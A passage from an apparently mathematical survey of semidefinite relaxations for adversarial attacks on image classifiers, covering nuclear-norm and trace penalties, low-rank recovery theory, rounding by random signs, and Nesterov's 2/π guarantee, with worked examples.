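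Both results guarantee only that some optimum has low rank, and a solver may return a different one. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the largest eigenvalue in the running example, $\lambda_{\max} = 3$, has multiplicity two. The rank-one matrix for $\eta = 0.1 \times (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$ is optimal, with value 0.03, but so is the rank-two matrix $\varepsilon^2 Q/6$. A solver that returns the rank-two matrix gives the right value but no perturbation. Penalising the trace of $X$ would not favour the rank-one matrix, because both matrices have trace $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$.

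## What the nuclear-norm term does

If the solver returns a matrix $X$ of rank two, an attacker can add a penalty on the nuclear norm of $X$ to try to get a rank-one solution. The penalty's effect depends on the other constraints, and under an $\ell_\infty$ budget it may have no effect, although such penalties often work well in low-rank recovery, where the task is to find the lowest-rank matrix that fits some data.

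### Why the nuclear norm stands in for rank

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. It is used as a substitute for the rank, which is the number of non-zero singular values, because minimising the rank over a convex set is hard in general and minimising the nuclear norm is a convex problem. For a positive semidefinite matrix the nuclear norm is the trace, which control engineers were already minimising in place of the rank. Fazel, Hindi and Boyd (2001) extended the idea to matrices of any shape in *A Rank Minimization Heuristic with Application to Minimum Order System Approximation*, and proved that, in one sense, no convex function is a better substitute.

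Fazel and colleagues prove that, on the set of matrices whose spectral norm (the largest singular value) is at most 1, the nuclear norm is the convex envelope of the rank, the largest convex function that never exceeds it. They use conjugate functions, but a shorter argument works for positive semidefinite matrices, whose nuclear norm is the trace. Let $\mu_i$ be the eigenvalues of $X$, each between 0 and 1. Their sum can't exceed the number of them that are non-zero, so the trace never exceeds the rank. Now suppose we draw a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then raise every eigenvalue above it to 1 and lower the rest to 0, keeping the eigenvectors fixed. Each $\mu_i$ becomes 1 with probability $\mu_i$, so the resulting matrices average to $X$ and their average rank is $\sum_i \mu_i = \mathrm{tr}\,X$. A convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values,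 so any convex function that never exceeds the rank also never exceeds the trace.

The limit on the spectral norm is essential, because doubling a matrix doubles its trace and leaves its rank unchanged. If the limit is $M$ instead of 1, the envelope becomes $\mathrm{tr}\,X/M$, which is a lower bound on the rank. In the running example, every matrix the SDP allows has trace at most 0.03, so $M = 0.03$ is a valid limit. The SDP's optimum $X^*$, which the attacker is trying to avoid, has rank two, with two eigenvalues of 0.015. The attacker wants a rank-one matrix such as $\eta\eta^{\top}$ for the corner $(0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$, whose single nonzero eigenvalue is 0.03. Both matrices have trace 0.03, so the envelope, which is the best convex substitute for rank, has the same value of 1 on both.

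### When minimising it recovers a low-rank matrix

Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, gave the first conditions under which the substitute is certain to work. Some unknown matrix $X_0$ of rank $r$ has produced data $b = \mathcal{A}(X_0)$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is a known linear map that returns far fewer numbers than the matrix has entries. The proposal is to find the matrix of smallest nuclear norm that satisfies $\mathcal{A}(X) = b$. Success depends on how much $\mathcal{A}$ distorts the size of low-rank matrices. The restricted isometry constant $\delta_r$ is the smallest number for which

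$$(1-\delta_r)\,\|X\|_F \;\le\; \|\mathcal{A}(X)\| \;\le\; (1+\delta_r)\,\|X\|_F$$

holds for every matrix of rank at most $r$, where $\|X\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If $\delta_{2r} < 1$, then $X_0$ is the only matrix of rank at most $r$ that fits the data. If $\delta_{5r} < 1/10$, minimising the nuclear norm finds it.

The proof of the second result writes the minimiser as $X_0 + R$, so $\mathcal{A}(R) = 0$. It splits $R$ into a part of rank at most $2r$ and a remainder whose rows and columns are orthogonal to those of $X_0$. Adding this remainder alone to $X_0$ would increase the nuclear norm by the remainder's own nuclear norm. Since the nuclear norm of $X_0 + R$ is no larger than that of $X_0$, the remainder can't have a larger nuclear norm than the first part. The proof then cuts the remainder into pieces of rank $3r$, in order of size.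 Unless $R = 0$, the isometry condition makes the combined image of the first part and the largest piece too big for the images of the other pieces to cancel.

Recht and colleagues show that several kinds of random map satisfy the condition with high probability. A constant times $rn\log n$ random equations suffice for an $n \times n$ matrix of rank $r$. They also say that checking the condition for a given map is at least as hard as solving the rank problem, and that the maps in many applications are not random.

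The attacker's problem most closely resembles phase retrieval, which is the problem of recovering a vector $\eta$ from the squares of its inner products with known vectors $a_i$, $b_i = (a_i^{\top}\eta)^2$. It arises in X-ray crystallography, where detectors record intensities but not phases. Lifting turns each equation into $\mathrm{tr}(a_i a_i^{\top}X) = b_i$. In *PhaseLift*, Candès, Strohmer and Voroninski (2011) minimised the trace of $X$ subject to these equations and $X \succeq 0$. They proved that, for random $a_i$, about $n\log n$ equations make $\eta\eta^{\top}$ the unique solution with high probability. In *Solving Quadratic Equations via PhaseLift*, Candès and Li (2012) reduced the number to a constant times $n$ and showed that one random choice of the $a_i$ works for every $\eta$ at once.

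The trace contributes little to these results. Candès and Li prove that $\eta\eta^{\top}$ is the only positive semidefinite matrix that satisfies the equations, so minimising any objective would give the same matrix. For example, with two inputs, suppose that $(\eta_1 + \eta_2)^2 = 0$ and $\eta_1^2 + \eta_2^2 = 1$. Two equations in the three unknown entries of the lifted matrix would normally leave a line of solutions. But these equations give $X_{12} = -\tfrac12$ and $X_{11} + X_{22} = 1$, and a non-negative determinant then requires $X_{11} = X_{22} = \tfrac12$, so the only solution is a rank-one matrix.

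A numerical test in *Rank-One Measurements of Low-Rank PSD Matrices Have Small Feasible Sets* (2020) supports this. It used 2,560 random measurements of an image. Fitting the equations with a matrix of small Frobenius norm did not give a unique solution, but requiring the matrix to be positive semidefinite gave nearly perfect recovery without a trace penalty. *Stable optimizationless recovery from phaseless linear measurements* (2012) also concludes that minimising the trace is unnecessary for random measurements, but it does not recommend that everyone abandon it, because the structure of the measurements affects how many are needed.

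### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

This question hardly arises in the fixed-budget attack, because the constraints involve only the diagonal of $X$ and the Jacobian appears in the objective. A matrix with $X_{12} = X_{21} = 1$ and zeros elsewhere has rank two and a zero diagonal, so $\delta_2$ is at least 1 for any network, and even the weaker theorem, on uniqueness, does not apply. In the running example, all four sign matrices, scaled to the budget, have the same diagonal, so the constraints cannot distinguish them.

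The Jacobian enters the constraints if the attacker prescribes how far each output should move, $(J_i\eta)^2 = b_i$, where $J_i$ is row $i$ of the Jacobian. This is phase retrieval with the Jacobian's rows as the known vectors. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs, which give ten equations for 3,072 unknowns, so there are nonzero perturbations $v$ with $Jv = 0$. For any such $v$, the rank-one matrix $vv^{\top}$ satisfies $\mathcal{A}(vv^{\top}) = 0$, so even $\delta_1$ is at least 1.

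An autoencoder looks more promising because it has as many outputs as inputs. Its narrow middle layer also creates directions with $Jv = 0$, but the matrix of smallest trace has no component along them, which limits the harm. For an autoencoder that compresses 784 pixels to 31 numbers, this leaves 784 equations in at most 31 effective unknowns, which might well be enough if the rows of the Jacobian were random vectors. A trained network's Jacobian is not random, and the condition is hard to check for a particular one.

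Even if the condition held, the recovery theorems would give no reason to expect a rank-one solution from the attacker's SDP. They assume that the data came from some $\eta$ and guarantee that the method will find it, but an attacker has no such data. If the attacker picks the $b_i$ freely, usually no perturbation will produce all of them, and an attacker who already had one that did would not need to recover it.

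### The smallest perturbation

When the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation with a given effect, the trace appears for a simpler reason. Since $\mathrm{tr}(\eta\eta^{\top}) = \|\eta\|_2^2$, the trace is the squared $\ell_2$ size of the attack, and it is already the objective:

$$\min_{X}\; \mathrm{tr}\,X \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{tr}(QX) \ge \theta^2,\quad X \succeq 0 .$$

As before, $\theta$ is the required length of the output change. There is only one constraint, so the relaxation is exact by Pataki's bound, and the minimum is $\theta^2/\lambda_{\max}$. In the running example, a squared change of 0.08 requires $\mathrm{tr}\,X = 0.08/3 \approx 0.0267$, so $\|\eta\|_2 \approx 0.163$. The low rank follows from the number of constraints, not from minimising the trace. As under an $\ell_2$ budget, a solver may return a rank-two matrix with the same trace.

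One optimal perturbation is $(0.115, -0.115, 0)$. Its $\ell_2$ length is 0.163, compared with 0.173 for the corner $(0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$, but it exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. Every other perturbation of length 0.163 that achieves the same linearised change also exceeds this budget.

Suppose the attacker therefore adds the $\ell_\infty$ budget, $X_{ii} \le 0.01$, to this problem. The only single perturbations that still reach 0.08 are the six corners found earlier, and their matrices have trace 0.03. But $\tfrac{8}{9}X^*$, which has rank two, also satisfies all the constraints, and its trace is only 0.0267. Minimising the trace thus selects a rank-two matrix over the available rank-one matrices, although the term is supposed to favour low rank.

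To find the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation instead, the attacker minimises the largest diagonal entry of $X$ rather than its trace. For a squared change of 0.08, the SDP gives $0.08/9 \approx 0.0089$, which corresponds to an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.094. The true minimum for the linear model is 0.1, so the relaxation gap remains.

### A penalty under a fixed budget

In the fixed-budget form, the attacker subtracts the trace from the effect:

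$$\max_{X}\; \mathrm{tr}(QX) - \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}\,X \quad\text{subject to}\quad X_{ii} \le \varepsilon^2,\quad X \succeq 0 ,$$

with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$. If the constraints were equalities, $X_{ii} = \varepsilon^2$, as in the SDP for maximum cut, every allowed matrix would have trace $n\varepsilon^2$. The penalty would then subtract the same constant from every candidate and could not affect which one is best. Candès and colleagues point out that their own objective becomes constant in the same way when the measurements determine the trace. In their case the equations still leave only one matrix, whereas fixing the diagonal leaves a large set.

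When the diagonal constraints are inequalities, the trace can vary, but a small enough penalty still doesn't change the solutions. The dual of the penalised problem requires $\mathrm{Diag}(d) - Q + \lambda I \succeq 0$, so each weight satisfies $d_i \ge Q_{ii} - \lambda$. As before, a positive weight forces $X_{ii} = \varepsilon^2$. If $\lambda$ is smaller than every $Q_{ii}$ (the squared column lengths of $J$), all the weights are positive and the whole diagonal is fixed. The trace is then constant, so the solution is also optimal without the penalty.

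In the running example every column has squared length 2, so the argument covers $\lambda < 2$. The symmetry of the example extends the result to 3. The eigenvalues of $Q - \lambda I$ are $3-\lambda$, $3-\lambda$ and $-\lambda$, which gives

$$\mathrm{tr}\big((Q-\lambda I)X\big) \;\le\; (3-\lambda)\,\mathrm{tr}\,X \;\le\; (3-\lambda)\times 0.03 \qquad\text{for } \lambda < 3 .$$

Only $X^*$ reaches this value, so the solution has rank two for every $\lambda$ below 3. Above 3, all the eigenvalues are negative and the best matrix is zero, which means no attack. At exactly 3, the zero matrix, $X^*$ and some rank-one matrices are all optimal, so no value of $\lambda$ forces the solution to have rank one.

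On other networks the penalty can make the problem easier by lowering the rank, but it can also exclude part of the attack. In the earlier case, the columns of $J$ are perpendicular and have squared lengths 10, 1 and 1. With $\lambda = 2$, the penalty on the second and third inputs exceeds their contribution to the squared output change, so the solution sets their entries to zero. The solution is then the rank-one matrix for $(0.1, 0, 0)$, which gives a squared output change of 0.10. The best perturbation within the budget moves all three inputs and achieves 0.12.

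The trace penalty is $\lambda\|\eta\|_2^2$ for a single perturbation $\eta$, and $\lambda$ times the average squared length for a mixture of perturbations. It therefore discourages Euclidean size, much as an additional $\ell_2$ budget would. It penalises a mixture of two equally long perturbations no more than a single perturbation of that length.

Some other penalties depend on how the eigenvalues are spread. *PhaseLiftOff* (2014) uses the trace minus the Frobenius norm, which for a non-zero positive semidefinite matrix is zero exactly when the rank is one. In the running example, this difference is 0.0088 for $X^*$ and zero for a corner, so with a weight above about 1.14 the corner scores higher than $X^*$. However, the penalty is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum, which is the kind of difficulty the relaxation was meant to remove.

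*Log-Det Heuristic for Matrix Rank Minimization* (Fazel, Hindi and Boyd, 2003) replaces the rank with the logarithm of a determinant and minimises it by solving a sequence of trace problems. Each round in effect gives a larger weight to directions in which the current matrix is small, which pushes small eigenvalues towards zero. This doesn't help in the running example, because the two non-zero eigenvalues of $X^*$ are equal. Both directions get the same weight, so except in a tie the next solution is again either $X^*$ or zero. Randomly changing the weights might break the symmetry, but the result would then depend on the random draw.

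### What the penalty does to the bound

The penalty lowers the score of every non-zero perturbation, so the penalised optimum, unlike the SDP's, isn't an upper bound on the linearised optimum. In the running example, the penalised optimum is $0.03(3-\lambda)$ for $\lambda$ up to 3. Once $\lambda$ exceeds one third, this is below 0.08, the squared change that an actual corner produces in the linear model.

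The repair is to add back the most that the penalty could have subtracted. Write $v_\lambda$ for the penalised optimum. Any perturbation in the box satisfies $\|\eta\|_2^2 \le n\varepsilon^2$, so

$$\eta^{\top}Q\,\eta \;=\; \big(\eta^{\top}Q\,\eta - \lambda\|\eta\|_2^2\big) + \lambda\|\eta\|_2^2 \;\le\; v_\lambda + \lambda n\varepsilon^2 .$$

For the running example this gives:

| $\lambda$ | Solution | Rank | Penalised optimum | After adding $\lambda n\varepsilon^2$ |
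|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $X^*$ | 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | $X^*$ | 2 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 2 | $X^*$ | 2 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 3 | not unique | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | zero | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The corrected bound can be looser than the bound from the SDP without a penalty, but never tighter, because the same inequality holds for every matrix the SDP allows. In the example with perpendicular columns and $\lambda = 2$, the penalised optimum is 0.08 and the corrected bound is 0.14, while the SDP without a penalty gives the exact value of 0.12. The value of $\mathrm{tr}(QX)$ at the penalised problem's solution is not necessarily an upper bound. In this example it is 0.10, which is below the true optimum.

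Certification work uses a limit on the trace in a similar way. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) bounds the margin of a ReLU network from below and imposes the limit $\mathrm{tr}\,X \le R^2$. If the solver's dual matrix has a slightly negative eigenvalue, subtracting $R^2$ times that eigenvalue's magnitude restores a valid bound, the same kind of repair as in Raghunathan and colleagues' dual. Chiu and Zhang choose $R$ large enough that the limit does not affect the optimum, and they control the rank with a separate constraint.

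### Limiting the nuclear norm of the perturbation itself

Several papers on adversarial attacks use the nuclear norm for a different purpose. They treat the perturbation as an image, with one matrix of pixel changes per colour channel, and limit the nuclear norm of each matrix. Suppose an attack on a 2 × 2 grey image changes the two pixels on the diagonal by 0.1 each. The image matrix has rank two and nuclear norm 0.2, while the lifted matrix is 4 × 4, with rank one and trace 0.02. The lifted matrix has rank one because it represents a single perturbation, whereas low rank in the image matrix would mean that the perturbation has a simple pattern of rows and columns.

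Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, replace the usual budget with a nuclear-norm budget $\|\eta\|_* \le \rho$ on the perturbation $\eta$, arranged as an image matrix. The linearised attack then has a closed form, as it does under the three common budgets. If $G$ is the gradient of the training loss arranged as an image, with top singular vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$, the best linear step is the rank-one matrix $\rho\,u_1v_1^{\top}$, which raises the linearised loss by $\rho$ times the largest singular value of $G$.

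Their attack repeats this step with the Frank–Wolfe method, which moves the current perturbation part of the way towards the best linear step and then recomputes the gradient. After $k$ iterations from the original image, the perturbation of a single channel has rank at most $k$. Each iteration needs only one pair of singular vectors, whereas PGD would need all of them to project onto the nuclear-norm ball. Kazemi and colleagues ignore the valid pixel range during the search and clip the final image, so the method is not guaranteed to converge to a stationary point of the constrained problem.

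The resulting images look blurred, which a viewer might take for an ordinary defect. The network already misclassified one CIFAR-10 image at a radius of 3, and the examples at radii of 5 to 30 show increasing blur. A variant divides the image into regions and concentrates the blur in some of them. In a later version, *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks*, Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2022) report that the attack brought an adversarially trained ImageNet model close to zero accuracy with half the $\ell_2$ distortion of attacks such as PGD. The PGD attack in their illustrated comparison works under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which tends to spread changes over every pixel, so the lower $\ell_2$ distortion partly results from the choice of budget.

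Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (*Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, 2024) fix the rank directly. They write each channel of the perturbation as a product $UV$, where $U$ has $r$ columns and $V$ has $r$ rows, and run gradient steps on the two factors. The table shows the share of images that models still classified correctly under attacks of equal $\ell_2$ size and under attacks of equal nuclear norm. The low-rank attacks of equal $\ell_2$ size were randomly initialised. Ranks are percentages of the largest possible rank.

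| Attack | Equal size in | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust (Rice 2020) | ImageNet, robust (Wong 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | – | 1.8% | 69.8% | 30.4% |
| Rank 10% | $\ell_2$ | 8.0% | 75.2% | 35.5% |
| Rank 50% | $\ell_2$ | 1.7% | 71.7% | 34.2% |
| Rank 10% | nuclear norm | 0.2% | 50.8% | 14.6% |
| Rank 50% | nuclear norm | 0.1% | 65.1% | 20.8% |

At equal $\ell_2$ size, the low-rank attack was about as strong as PGD on the standard model once the rank reached 50%, but weaker on both robust models. At equal nuclear norm, it was much stronger than PGD. That comparison favours low rank, because a low-rank matrix can have a larger $\ell_2$ size for the same nuclear norm. If all the non-zero singular values are equal, a 32 × 32 matrix of rank 3 has 3.3 times the $\ell_2$ size of a full-rank one. The memory saving also depends on a low rank. For a 224 × 224 image, the two factors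 hold about a fifth as many numbers as the full matrix at 10% rank, and exactly as many at 50%.

Both this attack and the one in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) are based on the observation that ordinary attacks are already close to low rank. Liu and colleagues also offer a proof. The smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that brings the linearised margin to zero is a multiple of the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, so it lies in the Jacobian's row space. With $C$ classes, this space has at most $C$ dimensions, far fewer than the number of pixels.

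The proof is correct for the linearised $\ell_2$ attack, but it establishes less than the paper concludes. A vector in a small subspace can still form an image matrix of full rank. For example, if the difference between the two rows forms the identity matrix when arranged as an image, the perturbation is a multiple of the identity. An iterative attack recomputes the Jacobian at every step, so its steps may lie in different subspaces. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, even one step can leave the subspace. In the running example, the rows of the Jacobian span the perturbations whose entries add up to zero, but the entries of $(0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$ add up to $-0.1$.

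Liu and colleagues measured how perturbations changed the singular values of 1,000 images per setting. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on a dataset of bird photographs. This doesn't measure the perturbation's own rank, since a perturbation can rotate an image's singular vectors without changing its singular values. A more direct test used only the top 20% of singular values to reconstruct perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack. The reconstructed attacks had a median $\ell_2$ norm of 2.44, against 2.27 for the originals, so the discarded part contributed little.

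The practical use is in black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only the network's outputs and must estimate a direction by trial. Liu and colleagues train an autoencoder on gradients from a different network and draw trial directions from its compressed representation. With HopSkipJump, which needs only the predicted label, this reduced the median $\ell_2$ perturbation from 1.63 to 1.07 on an ImageNet vision transformer and from 2.05 to 1.40 on an EfficientNet. The attack improves because it searches fewer directions. The method has no nuclear-norm penalty, and the decoder's output need not be a low-rank image.

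## Turning the matrix solution back into an attack

In the running example, no nuclear-norm penalty forces the SDP's solution $X^*$ to have rank one. It has rank two, so the attacker still has to turn it into a single perturbation, and any procedure that does this is called rounding. The usual choices are the top eigenvector of $X^*$, the signs of that eigenvector, and the signs of random vectors with covariance $X^*$, which is the only one of the three with a guarantee.

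### The top eigenvector

If $X = \eta\eta^{\top}$, the eigenvector with the non-zero eigenvalue is $\eta$ itself, up to length and sign, and the attacker recovers the perturbation exactly. When the rank is higher, a natural guess is to take the eigenvector $u$ with the largest eigenvalue and stretch it until its largest entry reaches the budget:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\frac{u}{\|u\|_\infty}.$$

The two non-zero eigenvalues of $X^*$ are equal, so every direction whose entries sum to zero is a top eigenvector, and the result depends on which one the software returns. The direction $(1,-1,0)$ becomes $(0.1,-0.1,0)$, which has a linearised effect of $6\varepsilon^2$. The direction $(2,-1,-1)$ becomes $(0.1,-0.05,-0.05)$, which has an effect of only $4.5\varepsilon^2$. Both are below the $8\varepsilon^2$ that the best corners give.

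Scaling wastes budget on every entry except the largest. The signs, $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u)$, use all of it. In the example they always work, because a non-zero vector whose entries add up to zero has at least one positive and one negative entry, and every such sign pattern is one of the six best corners. (An entry of exactly zero can take either sign, but it has to take one.)

On larger networks both versions can fail badly. Suppose a network consists of $k$ separate copies of the running example, each with its own inputs and outputs. One optimal matrix has $k$ copies of $X^*$ along its diagonal, and an eigenvector routine may return a vector that is non-zero in only one of these blocks. The scaled eigenvector then attacks only one copy of the network. Taking its signs does not help if the software turns zeros into plus signs, because three equal entries have no effect on a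 copy's output. Either way, the attack achieves at most $1/k$ of the optimum.

### Random signs

The random method uses the whole matrix. The attacker factors $X = VV^{\top}$, draws a vector $g$ of independent standard normal numbers, and sets

$$\eta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i^{\top}g),$$

where $v_i$ is row $i$ of $V$. The numbers $v_i^{\top}g$ have covariance $X$. *A sub-constant improvement in approximating the positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem* (2014) describes the same procedure with $g$ drawn from a sphere, which makes no difference because the length of $g$ does not affect any sign.

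Every row $v_i$ has length $\varepsilon$, since the optimal $X$ has $\varepsilon^2$ along its diagonal. (If an input has no effect on the linearised output, its diagonal entry may be smaller, but the attacker can raise it at no cost.) The plane through the origin perpendicular to $g$ splits the rows into two groups, and the sign records which side a row lies on. Two rows at an angle $\theta$ end up on opposite sides with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the product of their signs is on average

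$$1 - \frac{2\theta}{\pi} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\cos\theta), \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{X_{ij}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $X^*$, the rows are three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any line through the origin separates one of them from the other two, unless it runs along a row, which has probability zero. So every draw gives one of the six best corners and reaches $8\varepsilon^2$.

### The 2/π guarantee

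The 64% guarantee that limits the relaxation gap comes from Nesterov's *Semidefinite relaxation and nonconvex quadratic optimization* (1997). The proof shows that random signs achieve, on average, at least $2/\pi \approx 0.637$ of the SDP's optimum for any Jacobian.

Write $R = X/\varepsilon^2$, which has 1 along its diagonal, and let $\arcsin[R]$ be the matrix with entries $\arcsin R_{ij}$. Applying the formula above to every pair of inputs gives

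$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta^{\top}Q\,\eta\big] = \frac{2}{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(Q\arcsin[R]\big).$$

The series $\arcsin u = u + u^3/6 + 3u^5/40 + \cdots$ has only positive coefficients. So $\arcsin[R] - R$ is a sum, with positive weights, of the matrices with entries $R_{ij}^3$, $R_{ij}^5$ and so on. Each of these is positive semidefinite. To see why, take three independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance $R$ and multiply them entry by entry. The product has covariance $R_{ij}^3$, and every covariance matrix is positive semidefinite. The same argument works for the higher powers. Since $Q$ is positive semidefinite too, $\mathrm{tr}\big(Q(\arcsin[R] - R)\big)$ can't be negative, and therefore

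$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta^{\top}Q\,\eta\big] \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(QR) \;=\; \frac{2}{\pi}\times\text{SDP optimum}.$$

*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, notes that the argument needs $Q \succeq 0$ only at the end. The attacker's $Q = J^{\top}J$ always satisfies this condition. Without it, the ratio of the SDP's optimum to the exact optimum can grow like the logarithm of the number of inputs.

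The objective is a squared length, so some sign pattern moves the linearised output by at least $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ of the distance that the SDP allows. The abstract of the 1998 journal version expresses the same guarantee as a "relative accuracy" of $\pi/2 - 1 \approx 0.57$, which means that the SDP's optimum exceeds the exact one by at most 57%.

A single draw can fall below the average. According to the survey, a draw reaches the fraction $2/\pi - \delta$ with probability at least

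$$\frac{\delta}{1 - 2/\pi + \delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ this is about 12%, so 36 draws are enough to reach 58.7% of the SDP's optimum with 99% probability. An attacker who wants to guarantee the full $2/\pi$ can remove the randomness, as *The positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem with rank constraint* (2009) notes. This means fixing the random choices one at a time, never letting the conditional average drop.

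### Sharper guarantees when the rank is low

In the running example, the guarantee is $5.73\varepsilon^2$. This is less than the $6\varepsilon^2$ guaranteed by the greedy rule that Balda and colleagues used, and much less than the $8\varepsilon^2$ that every draw achieves.

Some of the shortfall disappears if the analysis takes the rank into account. Hildebrand (2021), in *Improving the constant in Nesterov's π/2-theorem*, computes a constant for each rank of the matrix that the attacker rounds. With rank two, the rows $v_i$ lie in a plane, at angles $\theta_i$, and the average product of two signs has a Fourier series in the angle $\theta = \theta_i - \theta_j$ between the rows:

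$$1 - \frac{2|\theta|}{\pi} = \frac{8}{\pi^2}\Big(\cos\theta + \frac{\cos 3\theta}{9} + \frac{\cos 5\theta}{25} + \cdots\Big), \qquad |\theta| \le \pi .$$

Every term gives a positive semidefinite matrix, so all but the first can be dropped, as in Nesterov's proof. This leaves a guarantee of $8/\pi^2 \approx 0.81$, or $7.30\varepsilon^2$ in the example. The constant falls to 0.75 for rank three, 0.69 for rank six and 0.67 for rank ten. At rank 77, the highest a CIFAR-10 attack can need, it is 0.64 and almost no improvement remains. An attacker whose solver returns a higher rank than necessary must first reduce the rank to benefit from the better guarantee.

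The structure of $Q$ can also help. When $Q$ is the Laplacian of a graph, only the edges matter. If the rows for an edge's two endpoints are at angle $\theta$, rounding gives them opposite signs with probability $\theta/\pi$, while the SDP counts the edge as $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ of a cut edge. The ratio of the first to the second is at least about 0.878, the Goemans–Williamson constant, which *Approximation algorithms for noncommutative CSPs* (2023) writes as a minimum over $\theta$. At 120 degrees the ratio is $(2/3)/(3/4) = 8/9$, as in the example. There is little reason to expect a trained network's $J^{\top}J$ to be a Laplacian, though, because the columns of $J$ would have to sum to zero and no two could have a positive inner product.

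The recovered value can be well below the SDP's optimum even when the rounding has worked. The survey analyses a family of two-output problems in which the $n$ columns of $J$ have equal length and are spread evenly over a half circle. The running example is the case $n = 3$, since reversing a column only changes the sign of one input. For every $n \ge 3$ in this family, each random draw gives a best possible corner, but the SDP's optimum is still too high. The excess is 12.5% for three inputs and 17% for four, and it approaches 23.4% as $n$ grows. It is all relaxation gap, so drawing more signs can't reduce it.

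With many outputs, the excess can come arbitrarily close to Nesterov's 57%, so a better analysis of this SDP can't improve the factor of $2/\pi$ in general. Briët and colleagues showed that no other polynomial-time method can guarantee a better factor either, unless P = NP.

### When the network already makes an error

If the attacker knows the prediction error $r = f(x) - y$, the objective is $\|J\eta + r\|_2^2$. The extra variable $t$ puts it in the same form as before, with $r$ as one more column of the Jacobian. The attacker draws signs for $\eta$ and $t$ together and reverses all of them if $t$ comes out as −1. Nesterov's proof carries over and gives

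$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\eta + r\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\pi}\,S ,$$

where $S$ is the SDP's bound on the whole squared error. But $\|r\|_2^2$ was there before the attack, and the attacker wants to know how much the error grows. If $B = S - \|r\|_2^2$ is the SDP's bound on the increase, the guarantee for the average increase is only

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\,B - \Big(1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\|r\|_2^2 .$$

This is worthless once $\|r\|_2^2$ exceeds about $1.75B$. Small budgets are the worst case, because $B$ shrinks with $\varepsilon$ and $r$ doesn't.

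With $r = (0.05, 0)$ in the running example, $S$ is 0.115 and the guaranteed average increase is 0.071, so little is lost. With $r = (2, 0)$, $S$ is 5.21 and the guaranteed average squared error is 3.32, less than the network's squared error of 4 without any attack. The SDP's solution still has rank one in this case and rounding finds the best corner, but the $2/\pi$ theorem doesn't imply this.

Subtracting $\|r\|_2^2$ from the objective doesn't help, because the proof requires a positive semidefinite form and $\|J\eta + t\,r\|_2^2 - t^2\|r\|_2^2$ can be negative. *Global Quadratic Optimization via Conic Relaxation* (Nesterov, 1998) also covers indefinite forms, but its guarantee for a box cut by a linear subspace weakens with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

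Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, make a different trade. They keep the full objective value and let the perturbation exceed the budget. Let $\bar\eta$ be the last column of the lifted matrix $Z$. They set

$$\eta = \bar\eta + \xi, \qquad \xi \text{ Gaussian with mean zero and covariance } X - \bar\eta\bar\eta^{\top},$$

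and take no signs. The average of $\eta_i$ is then $\bar\eta_i$ and the average of $\eta_i\eta_j$ is $X_{ij}$, so the average of any quadratic objective, linear terms included, equals the SDP's optimum exactly. The entries can be too large, by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. For classifiers whose score is a quadratic polynomial, this gives a clean alternative: with high probability, the algorithm either finds an adversarial perturbation of size at most $C\varepsilon\sqrt{\log n}$, for some constant $C$, or proves that none exists within $\varepsilon$.

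An attacker with a strict budget would have to shrink such a draw to fit. The largest absolute value among 3,072 independent standard normal numbers is typically about 3.7. Dividing a whole CIFAR-10 perturbation by 3.7 divides its squared linearised effect by about 14, whereas taking the signs of the draw loses at most 36% of that effect on average.

### The pixel range and the real network

A corner of the box may not be a valid image. If a pixel is black, a change of $-\varepsilon$ would make its value negative. The simplest fix is to clip the perturbed image to the valid range, but clipping can remove much of the effect. Suppose the first input of the running example can't go below zero. Clipping $(-0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ gives $(0, 0.1, 0.1)$, and the linearised effect drops from 0.08 to 0.02. Its negative, $(0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$, needs no clipping, so its effect stays at 0.08. The lifted matrix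 $X$ is the same for both, so an attacker who clips should try both signs of every draw.

It is better to put the range into the problem from the start. Chiu and Zhang do this in their certification work by merging the $\ell_\infty$ budget with the 0–1 pixel range, which gives each pixel its own interval. For the attack, let $c_i$ be the midpoint of the interval of allowed changes to pixel $i$ and $h_i$ half its width. Then $\eta = c + \mathrm{Diag}(h)\rho$ with every $\rho_i$ between −1 and 1, and

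$$\|J\eta + r\|_2^2 = \big\|J\,\mathrm{Diag}(h)\,\rho + (r + Jc)\big\|_2^2 .$$

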